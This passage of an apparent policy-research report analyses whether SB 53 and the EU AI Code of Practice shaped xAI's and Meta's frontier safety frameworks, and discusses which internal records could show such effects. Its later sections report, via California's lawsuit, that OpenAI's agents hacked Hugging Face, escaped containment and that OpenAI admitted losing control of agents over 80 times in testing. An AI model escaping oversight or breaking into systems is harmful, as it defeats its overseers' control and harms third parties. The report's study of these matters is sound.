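| Critical safety incidents | Named staff who monitor for "critical incidents" |
| Internal governance to ensure the company follows its framework | Periodic audits of how the company implements the framework |

The first row is the closest match. SB 53 names three kinds of standard, and xAI gives one example of each in the same order. METR quotes this SB 53 provision in the November version of its template.

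In August, xAI focused on events causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures it had already used in its February draft. The July draft of SB 53 used nearly the same figures, so someone who compared only the bill and the August document might wrongly conclude that xAI was working from the bill. A match with a law counts as borrowing only if the company's earlier versions lack it. xAI's December definition of a catastrophe meets that test, because xAI replaced its own threshold of 100 deaths with California's lower one.

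SB 53 therefore almost certainly caused the new title, the declaration of compliance and the passages tied to the statute. It very probably determined the date as well, since few companies would otherwise publish a safety policy in the week between Christmas and New Year, and Anthropic published its compliance document in the same month.

The evidence that SB 53 changed what xAI does is much weaker. Thirty-nine of the 43 commitments in the August version did not change materially. xAI kept the same benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and the same two numerical limits on deployment. One required a model to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and the other concerned honesty.

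A drafting error also suggests that xAI made the new version by pasting the old text into a new file without proofreading it. In the description of a biology benchmark, a footnote and a page number from the August PDF interrupt a sentence. Such an error is more likely if xAI was hurrying to meet a deadline than if it was rethinking its safety policy.

The five additions may also describe things xAI had done for years, such as encrypting its model weights. Showing that xAI changed its conduct would require other evidence, such as a job advertisement for an auditor.

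### June 2026: the Code's sentences and xAI's verbs

Six months later, xAI rewrote most of the framework, this time basing it on European law. In the June text, xAI (2026) cites the Code's safety chapter in two footnotes and uses the Code's terms throughout, but doesn't name SB 53. It writes that "early analysis" established four main areas of risk, the same four the Code specifies, and adds in one of the footnotes that this analysis followed the Code.

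xAI's section on analysing risks has the same five steps as the Code, in the same order. In the first step, xAI lists nearly all the sources of information the Code suggests, from web searches to interviews with members of the public. The Code offers these as examples to choose from, and xAI also introduces them with "such as", so a reader can't tell which ones xAI uses.

The section on deciding whether to release a model is closer still, but xAI changed it in important places.

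| The Code | xAI's June framework |
|---|---|
| A signatory goes ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable | The same sentence, with xAI as the subject |
| If they are not acceptable, it "will" withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary | xAI "may" limit some features to trusted users |
| It "will" implement safety or security mitigations | xAI "may" add controls for particular kinds of user |
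| It "will" carry out another round of risk assessment | xAI "may" do so |
| It defines measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached | xAI says it reviews "the risk tiers" but defines none |

xAI had already described the two measures about users in its December framework. It fitted its existing policy into the Code's structure and left out the Code's strongest remedies, withdrawal and recall.

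xAI most likely worked directly from the Code rather than from METR's template. The template's headings for identifying, analysing and accepting risks are nearly the same as xAI's, but the template takes them from the Code, so the similarity doesn't show that xAI used the template. xAI's framework also lacks material that METR added, including parts that would have given it concrete tiers. For example, METR suggests a cyber tier for models that can solve, half the time, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. It also suggests identity checks for users who want access to dangerous capabilities.

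The wording of the June text makes it almost certain that the Code shaped it, but the date adds little evidence. xAI published the text 33 days before EU enforcement began, which is outside the three-week window, and exactly six months after the previous version, so a half-yearly review would explain the timing just as well.

Borrowed wording shows that the drafters consulted the law, but it is little evidence of a company's conduct if another signatory could have published the same sentence by changing only the company's name. That is true of most of xAI's new section on risk analysis. METR warns users of its November template about a related problem. The template is designed to meet both sets of rules, but METR does not believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

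xAI assessed the risk of manipulation in its Grok 4.20 system card in April, two months before its framework listed that risk. The June framework therefore can't have prompted the assessment, but the Code may well have, since it had applied to xAI since the previous August.

### The missing honesty limit

The largest loss of detail in June concerned MASK, a test of honesty. MASK compares what a model says when asked a neutral question with what it says under pressure to lie. The limit changed with each stage of the framework:

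- **February 2025.** xAI gave a lying rate below 50% as an example of a possible threshold.
- **August and December 2025.** xAI made a dishonesty rate below one in two its criterion for deploying a model, as far as loss of control was concerned.
- **June 2026.** xAI removed the limit and no longer named the test. It now bases the decision on evaluations and "an overall judgment" of all the evidence.

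The old limit was lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed. But an outsider could check whether a model met it, which nobody can do in the same way with an overall judgement. xAI also dropped the limit on biology and chemistry questions in the same revision.

The Code can explain why xAI replaced the honesty limit. It requires tiers to refer to a model's capabilities and allows propensities only as an addition. MASK measures a propensity, how readily a model lies, so a lawyer checking the December framework against the Code would have found the criterion for loss of control inadequate.

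The Code doesn't so easily explain why xAI put no number in its place. The Code requires measurable tiers for loss of control and does not let signatories substitute a looser criterion for that risk. CSET points out that fixing criteria in advance is meant to stop companies from adjusting their tolerance shortly before a release. Because xAI relies on an overall judgement, it can still do that.

xAI may have put its tiers in a fuller document for the AI Office, since the Code requires companies to publish only a summary. In that case the Code would explain why the numbers disappeared from public view. However, xAI presents the June document as its framework, not as a summary of one.

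A wish for more discretion explains the change more simply. Suppose, again for illustration, that a company that replaced its limit only to satisfy the Code had a 30% chance of publishing no numbers, and a company that wanted more discretion had an 80% chance. The ratio of 0.375 would lower the probability that the Code was the reason from 50% to 27%. The MASK scores in xAI's system cards would be better evidence, because a company whose newer models were approaching the limit would have had a strong motive to remove it.

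SB 53 might have contributed by making the limit enforceable from 1 January. But xAI kept the number when it revised the document specifically for that law in December. This counts against the explanation, though less strongly because the revision was rushed.

SB 53's duty to justify material modifications should at least have led xAI to explain why it removed the honesty limit. The Act doesn't define a material modification, and Zhu's definition applies to single commitments, not to the framework as a whole, but it would be hard to argue that a rewrite with 44 material changes doesn't qualify. xAI appears not to have met this duty, unless it published its reasons somewhere Zhu did not find them.

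## Meta: a company that refused to sign the EU Code

xAI signed the Code's safety chapter and later copied whole sentences from it. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, so it looks like the comparison the other cases lack. If the signatories changed in some way after August 2025 and Meta did not, signing may have been the cause. If Meta made the same change, the signatories might have made it without signing.

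Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Commission published the final Code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes him objecting that the Code created "a number of legal uncertainties" and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also argued that it could slow AI progress in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. He was objecting to what the Code adds to the Act, so we expect Meta to leave out whatever only the Code requires.

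But Meta remained subject to European law. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, explains that the Act's safety requirements cover any company that used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the AI Office gives it a waiver. In its guidelines, the Commission says it expects non-signatories to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares those measures with the Code's. It also warns that non-signatories may face more requests for information. A company that refuses to sign therefore has good reason to study the Code and to write a framework that compares well with it.

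Meta is no control at all for SB 53, which applies whether or not a company signed the Code.

### The framework Meta had when SB 53 began

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework, version 1.1 |
| 28 March 2025 | Meta replaces the file without changing the version number |
| 18 July 2025 | Meta refuses to sign the EU Code |
| 2 August 2025 | EU duties begin |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
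| 7 April 2026 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 |
| 8 April 2026 | Meta launches its Muse Spark model |
| 2 August 2026 | EU enforcement begins |

Meta appears to have relied on its 2025 Frontier AI Framework for the first 96 days of SB 53. The changelog in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists only two versions, from February 2025 and April 2026. Zhu found no separate compliance document from Meta, and METR still listed the Frontier AI Framework as Meta's policy in December 2025.

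Meta's old framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks, whereas SB 53 also counts a model evading control as a catastrophic risk. In the changelog, Meta describes incident response and reports on internal use as additions, and SB 53 requires a framework to cover both. The law firm ZwillGen had warned that developers might need to update their existing safety protocols to make them as detailed as SB 53 requires.

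Meta may have thought the old text was sufficient, or it may have been late. The Act's framework duty also may not have applied yet. If Muse Spark was Meta's first model above the Act's compute threshold, the duty would have started only when training began, some time before the April launch.

In the changelog, Meta also omits the March 2025 replacement that narrowed the framework's scope, and it quotes the narrower definition of frontier AI as the old one. A reader would not learn that Meta's original scope statement was broader.

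### Predictions for the April revision

The possible causes predict different contents and dates:

- **SB 53** predicts additions that match the statute's list of topics, in its terms where those are distinctive, and a publication date around 1 January 2026.
- **The EU rules** predict the Code's vocabulary and its four risks, including harmful manipulation, and a date before August 2025 or August 2026.
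- **A new model or a reorganised laboratory** predicts a date close to a launch, new people in charge, and tests suited to what the model can do. It also predicts some commitments that no law requires.

Muse Spark was the first of a new family of models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. It was also Meta's first model since the company hired Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*).

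The framework's date is clearly closer to the launch of Meta's Muse Spark model than to the start of SB 53 or of EU enforcement. Meta dated the framework 7 April and announced it the next day, when it launched the model. SB 53 had taken effect more than three months earlier, and EU enforcement began nearly four months later.

Meta's explanation also points to the model rather than the law as the cause. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announces the new framework, says that advanced models need an approach to safety that "scales with the technology". It mentions no law. The changelog gives no legal reason either. Its entries describe what changed but not why, although Meta promises in the same document to record a justification for each modification there.

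Meta's silence about the law is only weak evidence that the law didn't cause the changes to its safety policy. Meta had just accused European regulators of overreach, so it might not have wanted to credit them, or California's regulators, with improving the policy. Meta does refer once to "evolving regulatory requirements" as a possible reason to publish extra safety reports.

### Matching the additions to the laws

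Zhu counted 81 material changes between the two versions, most of them additions. Meta added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, weakened 11 and left another 25 materially unchanged. The changelog omits 34 of the 81 changes and mentions another 20 without making clear what changed.

| Change in April 2026 | SB 53 | EU rules | New model or laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control becomes a risk domain | Required | Required | Expected for a more autonomous model |
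| Protocol for whistleblowers | Required, in very similar words | Required, in different words | Not expected |
| Summaries of internal-use risk for authorities | Required | Weaker match | Not expected |
| Frontier AI defined partly by 10^26 operations | Same figure | The EU figure is 10^25 | Not expected |
| Review if adequacy or adherence is in doubt, and at least yearly | Only the yearly review | Very similar words | Not expected |
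| Chief AI officer responsible for the whole process | Governance required, but no particular post | Governance required, but no particular post | Expected |
| Published description of how each model should behave | Not required | Not required in public | Plausible |
| Harmful manipulation | Not required | Required by the Code, but absent | Not expected |

The whistleblower protocol is the best evidence that SB 53 influenced Meta. Meta says that staff will be able to report catastrophic risks that pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", a phrase from the statute. It says they can report anonymously and will get regular updates on the status of their report and the steps taken to resolve it. The Act, as Kodama and Chen quote it, requires an anonymous channel with monthly updates on the same two matters. Meta's drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at all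 of this independently.

Meta also wrote that it was still "developing" this protocol, three months after the whistleblower rules took effect. Its existing complaints policy may have met the duty in the meantime. The passage is evidence of a plan, but it does not show that Meta had changed its practice by April.

Several other clauses also resemble the Act. Meta promises to give "relevant authorities" a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the Act requires a similar summary for California's Office of Emergency Services. Meta also promises to protect model weights from theft or tampering by internal and external actors, which is close to the Act's phrase "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Finally, Meta says it will explain its redactions where it can. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, the Act lets developers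 redact trade secrets if they describe the nature of the redaction.

Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) gives the Act's threshold as more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", and Meta uses the same phrase. The shared figure is weaker evidence of the Act's influence than it looks, because Microsoft was already using it in February 2025, before the bill included the duty to publish safety protocols.

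Meta's framework omits or only thinly covers some of what SB 53 requires. It has no section on the national, international and industry-consensus standards that a framework must address, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points out, and refers only generally to best practices. The Act also covers nuclear and radiological weapons, which Meta lists only as "emerging" risks. Meta is still considering whether and how to test for them, and argues that the main obstacle to a nuclear weapon is getting the materials, not the expertise. Meta would probably have filled both gaps if it had written the framework mainly to comply with SB 53.

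### European wording without a signature

Meta's framework also contains language from the Code that Meta refused to sign. Meta promises to update the framework when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the framework's adequacy, or Meta's adherence to it, "has been materially undermined", or at least every twelve months. The Code requires a new assessment under conditions worded almost identically. Of these, SB 53 requires only the yearly review.

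Meta also defines loss of control as losing the ability to "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" an AI system. The Code's definition uses the same verbs, except for "contain". Google had used both passages in September 2025, so Meta's drafters could have taken them from Google's documents without reading the Code. Either way, the wording most likely originated in the Code, which Meta had publicly rejected.

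The obvious reason is the AI Act, since a company that expects to compare its measures with the Code's, one by one, will find this easier if its framework uses the same terms. Competition is another possible reason, because a new safety team might read Google's framework and keep the clauses it liked. The public record isn't enough to distinguish between the two.

Meta didn't add harmful manipulation to its framework, the one addition that would have clearly suggested European influence. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), a report on the Commission's announcement, developers of the most advanced models must address this risk, even if they haven't signed the Code. Meta may do so in a document it gives only to the AI Office. Its stated reason for leaving manipulation out is that the framework covers only catastrophes whose effects are immediate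 or impossible to remedy. Meta says it deals with more gradual harms elsewhere.

Meta's refusal is useful evidence about whether signing the Code led companies to list manipulation as a risk. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all signed the safety chapter and eventually listed manipulation, while Meta did neither. If signing made no difference and exactly one of the five was going to omit the risk, there was a one-in-five chance that it would be Meta. The pattern is therefore at most five times as likely if signing mattered as if it did not.

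That only modestly supports the earlier conclusion that the Code led signatories to list manipulation, because Meta may be reluctant to make public promises about manipulation whatever it thinks of the Code. It runs Facebook and Instagram, and its business depends on holding people's attention.

### From "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations"

Meta's most striking change was to its instructions for dangerous models. In 2025, the instruction was "Do not release" for a model rated high-risk and "Stop" for one rated critical-risk. In 2026, these became "Deploy with mitigations" and "Develop with Mitigations". Meta states this change plainly in the changelog, unlike most of the other revisions.

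The old rule was less absolute than its label, because staff were also told to reduce a high-risk model's risk to moderate. METR quotes a promise to stop developing a critical-risk model only if Meta could not mitigate the risk. Under the new rule, Meta may deploy a high-risk model only after validating that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. The main difference is that the default has changed from prohibition to conditional permission. Zhu counts the high-risk change as a weakening but notes that parts of it made the rule stricter.

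Meta also made the thresholds easier to reach. The main test used to be whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and is now whether it could "substantially contribute to" one, so more models should count as high-risk. A company that widens a category has a reason to soften the consequences for the models in it, even without a new law.

Neither set of rules called for the softer wording. SB 53 could have encouraged it by making Meta's promises enforceable, since a breach of "Do not release" is easier to prove than a failure to mitigate adequately. But Meta left the old promise in place for 14 weeks after the Act took effect and replaced it only when it had a model to launch. Anthropic similarly left its pause commitment in place for nearly eight weeks. The rating Muse Spark received before Meta applied its safeguards would be useful evidence, because a high rating would have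 given Meta a reason to replace the old rule before launch.

### Which explanations survive

The revision had several causes. The launch of Muse Spark almost certainly determined its timing. SB 53 very probably led to the whistleblower protocol and the promise of internal-use summaries, and it may have shaped the clauses on security and redaction. The wording of the review clause and the definition of loss of control probably came from the Code, either directly or through Google.

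Any of the three causes could have led Meta to add loss of control as a risk, so the addition is not evidence for one over the others. Meta says it tested Muse Spark for this kind of autonomy and found the model was not capable enough to pose the risk. A developer launching a more capable model would have had reason to run such tests even without a law.

The new laboratory best explains the commitments that go beyond both sets of rules. Meta promises to publish a description of each model's intended behaviour and report how closely the model follows it. It also gives numerical examples of its criteria for accepting risk, such as a score of at least 40% on MASK, the honesty test that xAI dropped from its framework nearly three months later. SB 53 would have allowed Meta to publish much vaguer criteria.

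The launch and the law are also partly linked. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model, and Meta published its first Safety & Preparedness Report with Muse Spark. Meta may have published the report because the law required one, with the launch determining the timing. However, competitors had been releasing system cards for years, so a laboratory trying to catch up with them might have published a report even without the law.

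A launch far from any legal date would be a better test of whether model releases determine when Meta revises its framework. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced the company's most capable models on 12 October, ten weeks after EU enforcement began and more than eleven weeks before the next American laws take effect. A new version of the framework at that point would suggest that Meta revises it when it has new models to release.

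For the European rules, the most useful document would be a gap analysis, if Meta has written one. It would show, measure by measure, where Meta follows the Code and where it does something else, a comparison that no signatory has to provide. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August 2026. If Meta received one, its answer may contain much of this comparison, but Meta has no duty to publish it.

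## Evidence from inside the companies

If Meta has compared its own measures with the EU Code, that analysis would explain far more than its published framework. The other developers hold similar records. Outsiders can learn from public documents what a company promised and roughly when, but not who decided on a change, when or why they decided, or whether anyone then ran a different test.

Process tracing is meant to follow the steps that lead to a decision. Bennett and Checkel explain that the term comes from cognitive psychology, where it referred to techniques for examining the intermediate steps in people's thinking as they make decisions. Alexander George borrowed it in 1979 for explaining historical cases. At AI companies, most of the intermediate steps are recorded in files that outsiders have never seen.

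### What each kind of record could show

The table ranks seven sources, best first, by how well they could show whether a law changed a company's testing. The ranking is a judgement, and it favours records that people made at the time of a decision, for colleagues who needed them, over accounts they gave later.

| Source | If the law caused the change | If it did not | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
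| Internal memos and dated drafts | A memo gives the legal duty as the reason for a new test | A plan from before the duty became known already includes the test | Legal advice is usually privileged |
| Test logs | Staff first run the test after the duty became known and repeat it on the legal schedule | The first run is older, or follows an incident or a jump in capability | Logs give dates but rarely reasons |
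| Court records | Engineers testify under oath that they added the test to comply | They give another reason, and the exhibits agree | The parties look for evidence on a different question |
| Regulators' files | A test first appears after a regulator's question, or a changelog cites the duty | The company describes the test as long-standing, with earlier results | Companies write them for the regulator |
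| Budgets and hiring | Managers fund extra evaluators and computing time for required tests | The company hires compliance lawyers, and its evaluation budget follows its old plan | Budget headings are broad |
| Whistleblower disclosures | An employee reveals messages ordering the test because of the law | An employee reveals that the company made the promise and tested nothing new | People rarely risk their jobs to disclose routine compliance |
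| Interviews | Staff in different teams separately describe the same legal trigger | They describe plans older than the law | Faulty memory, loyalty and confidentiality agreements |

The top two sources work best together because a memo can give the reason for a test and a log can prove that staff ran it, but one alone may not establish both.

The pattern of a company's testing can also help show whether a law caused it. A company worried about dangerous capabilities will concentrate on its strongest models, while one following a rule will also test models it expects to pass, at whatever intervals the rule sets. Repeated, uneventful tests of a weaker model would therefore be better evidence of a legal cause than a dramatic new test of the strongest one.

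Hiring is the easiest of these to observe because companies advertise jobs. But an advertisement for a compliance lawyer shows only that the law created compliance work, which few people would dispute.

### The letter that explained a Norwegian reform

*The Shadow Effect of Courts* (Pavone and Stiansen, 2022) examines why Norway suddenly changed a benefits policy in 2019, using the kind of record that researchers on AI companies lack. For years, Norway's welfare agency had restricted benefits for people who travelled elsewhere in the European Economic Area, although European law protected their right to those benefits. The agency wrongly assessed at least 2,400 cases, and 48 people went to jail.

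When the government admitted the error in October 2019, senior officials blamed ignorance. The agency's director spoke of "a collective misinterpretation" of the law. Documents the government later released contradict this. The agency's own directorate had doubts by 2009. From June 2017, an appeals body within the labour ministry repeatedly ruled against the agency, but the agency carried on as before.

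On 19 November 2018 the appeals body wrote that it was considering asking the EFTA Court, an international court, for an opinion on the policy. Within a month the agency had stopped processing complaints about the policy. In January the agency asked the foreign ministry whether it could argue that the appeals body had no right to go to the court, and the ministry gave a discouraging reply.

On 24 January 2019 the agency wrote to the labour ministry and recommended a change of practice. It said that moving closer to the appeals body's view "will reduce the likelihood" of a referral to the court. It added that Norway would then have more freedom to decide the matter itself.

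This letter is strong evidence partly because it was written before the ministry approved the change and was addressed to the people who could approve it. Pavone and Stiansen stress that such officials did not expect the public to read their correspondence. The stated reason was also embarrassing, since the agency was proposing to obey the law to keep a court from examining the policy.

The agency had already tried to block the referral, which suggests that it cared about the court too and wasn't just choosing whichever argument would persuade the ministry. Officials also ignored warnings for years, which fits badly with the main rival explanation, that they acted once they understood the law.

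Even this archive has gaps. The officials left no minutes of their meeting on 18 January 2019, contrary to normal procedure. The letter also explains only the first, narrow reform, which covered short stays and future cases. Pavone and Stiansen can't establish why the government later extended the reform to all stays and reopened old cases, because the Attorney General's opinion that allegedly guided the decision remains confidential.

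European law had bound Norway throughout this period, but the policy changed only when a particular body threatened to involve a court. Someone studying an AI company should therefore check when a law took effect and also look for similar pressure, such as a letter from California's Attorney General or a question from the AI Office.

### The records that investigators are collecting

California has the most advanced case. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

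The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200 and following) and Civil Code section 3494, on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The state could still bring SB 53 into the case through the Unfair Competition Law, which also covers business practices that break other laws.

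The likely reason for relying on older laws is that SB 53 didn't cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that this was a mistake.

The lawsuit could reveal a lot about testing. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, ran experiments in a flawed environment and missed signs that its agents had escaped. To prove this, the state's lawyers will want the policies, the test records and the monitoring alerts, but they have much less reason to ask why OpenAI wrote its compliance document.

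The subpoenas have produced little so far. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Those communications are a poor substitute for messages between colleagues. In the lawsuit, OpenAI will have to give the state more, but the public will see mainly what the parties file in court or use at trial. A judge can seal trade secrets, and a settlement could keep most of the material private.

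Other plaintiffs are also seeking records. Fortune (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that the state's Attorney General accused the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. Any warnings from before SB 53 would help show what OpenAI was already testing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating several developers. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so its investigators have no special reason to ask about SB 53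 or the EU Code. But executives may have to explain under oath when and why their companies introduced a safeguard.

| Record | What it could reveal | Will the public see it? |
|---|---|---|
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI's internal policies, test records and testimony | Court filings and trial evidence, unless a judge seals them |
| California's subpoenas | Details of incidents and security | Only what the state uses in court or chooses to release |
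| FTC demands | Documents and executives' testimony | Probably only if the FTC brings a case or announces a settlement |
| Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services | What went wrong and when the company found out | Not individually; the office's anonymised summaries begin in 2027 |
| Internal-use risk summaries to the same office | How a company assesses models that only its staff use | No |
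| Framework updates sent to the EU AI Office | The full text, with a changelog giving reasons | No, apart from any summary the company publishes |

The confidential filings are better suited to the causal question than the court cases are. A series of risk summaries could show when a company began an assessment, and the EU changelogs could show why it revised its framework. But companies send these filings because of the rules, so the filings don't cover the period before the rules unless a company describes its earlier practice. California's anonymised summaries won't help trace a single company's response, because readers won't know which developer each incident belongs to.

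Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law is much less suited to generating evidence about its own effects. California could get more of that evidence by asking companies to state in their filings when they first ran each test.

The investigations might help show whether the new laws changed developers' behavior, but they also make it harder to isolate the laws' effects. If a court orders OpenAI to change its testing, the order will be the most direct cause of that change. Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could change how it designs its models. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that companies were also starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Trump in the autumn of 2026. Each of these could also explain changes that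 developers make from now on, so records from before July 2026 are the most useful for judging SB 53 and the EU Code.

### How far to believe a stated reason

Companies have reasons both to exaggerate a law's influence and to play it down. A developer that wants to please a regulator may credit the law for a test it had already planned. One that wants to look responsible may describe a legal duty as its own idea, and one that opposes further rules may insist that the existing ones changed nothing. The same company may give different accounts to different audiences.

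As with Microsoft's changelog, a statement is stronger evidence when the speaker would have been less likely to make it if it were false. Statements against the speaker's interest are therefore relatively strong evidence. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a company under investigation has no obvious reason to inflate that number. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, says that an OpenAI spokesperson described most of the cases the company had identified as low severity. That is weaker evidence, because the company would probably have said it whether or not it was true.

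The admission reached the public through a complaint that the state's lawyers wrote to win a case, and "lost control" may be their phrase for a range of different events. OpenAI's original answer would be better evidence than the state's description of it.

When a document was written also matters, because once a dispute begins, people know that lawyers may read what they write. For OpenAI's testing, the natural dividing line is 21 July 2026, when the company disclosed the incident. An engineer's message from June saying "we only run this because of the Code" would be much stronger evidence than a company blog post from October saying the same.

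Interviews rank last because they usually combine both problems. The people who agree to talk have reputations to protect, and they talk after the event. An interviewer in Norway in late 2019 would have heard much the same story from the welfare agency's director, the Attorney General and the Director of Public Prosecutions. Their agreement would have looked like strong confirmation, but the archive contradicts their account.

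An interviewer can reduce the risk by asking for dates and documents before reasons, and by asking, without mentioning the law, what a team had planned for the following year. Talking to the engineers who ran the tests also helps, since lawyers and policy staff are more likely to have prepared the official explanation.

Even people outside the companies may not stay independent. One contributor to the Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic and a third at OpenAI. Such people know the subject from more than one side, but an interviewer should ask who employed them during the events and who employs them now.

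Whistleblowers give up more by speaking, which makes them more credible, but their evidence will lean towards failures. SB 53 protects employees who report violations or serious dangers, and an employee who knows that the company added a test because of the law has neither to report. Late amendments also narrowed who qualifies for protection, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Even if every public disclosure describes a company ignoring the law, the law may have worked elsewhere.

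### Writing down predictions first

Researchers have not yet seen most of these records, so they can decide now what each one would mean. Otherwise, almost any release could seem to confirm what they already believed. Someone who credits SB 53, for example, could say that OpenAI was preparing for the law if logs showed a new test in November 2025, or that the law had just taken effect if the test first appeared in March 2026.

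Pavone and Stiansen reasoned that a campaign group's letter threatening to sue would have supported the usual theory, in which outside litigation drives reform, while officials threatening to go to court without such pressure would support their own. They found no sign of an organised litigation campaign. They published their source material in *Supplementary Materials for “The Shadow Effect of Courts”* (2021), so readers can check their interpretation.

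For OpenAI, a suitable claim might be: "Between August 2025 and the July 2026 incident, OpenAI ran at least one new test for loss of control that it would not have run without SB 53 or the EU Code." Ending the period at the incident rules out the possibility that the incident prompted the test. The table gives illustrative probabilities for three findings, assuming that investigators release all the relevant records.

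| Finding | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logs show a new test for loss of control in this period | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| A document from the period gives the rules as the reason for the test | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.61 |
| Staff repeated the test on the legal schedule, even for models they expected to pass | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.56 |

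Suppose the logs show a new test, but the other two findings are missing. Assume even odds at the start and independent findings. If the court released the records where the missing findings would appear, the probability of the claim falls to 39%. If it released only the logs, the missing findings aren't evidence either way, and the probability rises to about 65%. Researchers should therefore write down in advance which records would have to be public before a missing document counts against the claim.

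The plan should also include rules for discounting sources, such as giving little weight to any reason a company offered after July 2026. The researcher can prove that the plan came first by depositing it in a public registry or publishing its hash.

Advance predictions make it harder to change the criteria later, hold the rival explanation to a tougher standard, or give a document more weight after learning which side it supports. Reweighting the letter was a real temptation in the Norwegian case, where the verdict under López and colleagues' count-based method depended on how many ordinary observations the letter counted as.

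But a plan can't correct for a biased release of records. When López and colleagues counted the letter as ten ordinary observations, the evidence comfortably passed their thresholds. It would have failed if the search had been about 1.67 times as likely to find evidence for the theory as evidence against it. A company that chooses which documents to hand over could easily create a bias of that size.

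Researchers also can't list every useful document beforehand, as Pavone and Stiansen acknowledge. To classify unexpected documents, they could borrow a procedure that López and colleagues used on published studies. Two AI agents classified each observation separately, one giving the original authors the benefit of the doubt and the other challenging their interpretation. López and colleagues counted only the observations on which both agents agreed, then checked the coding by hand.
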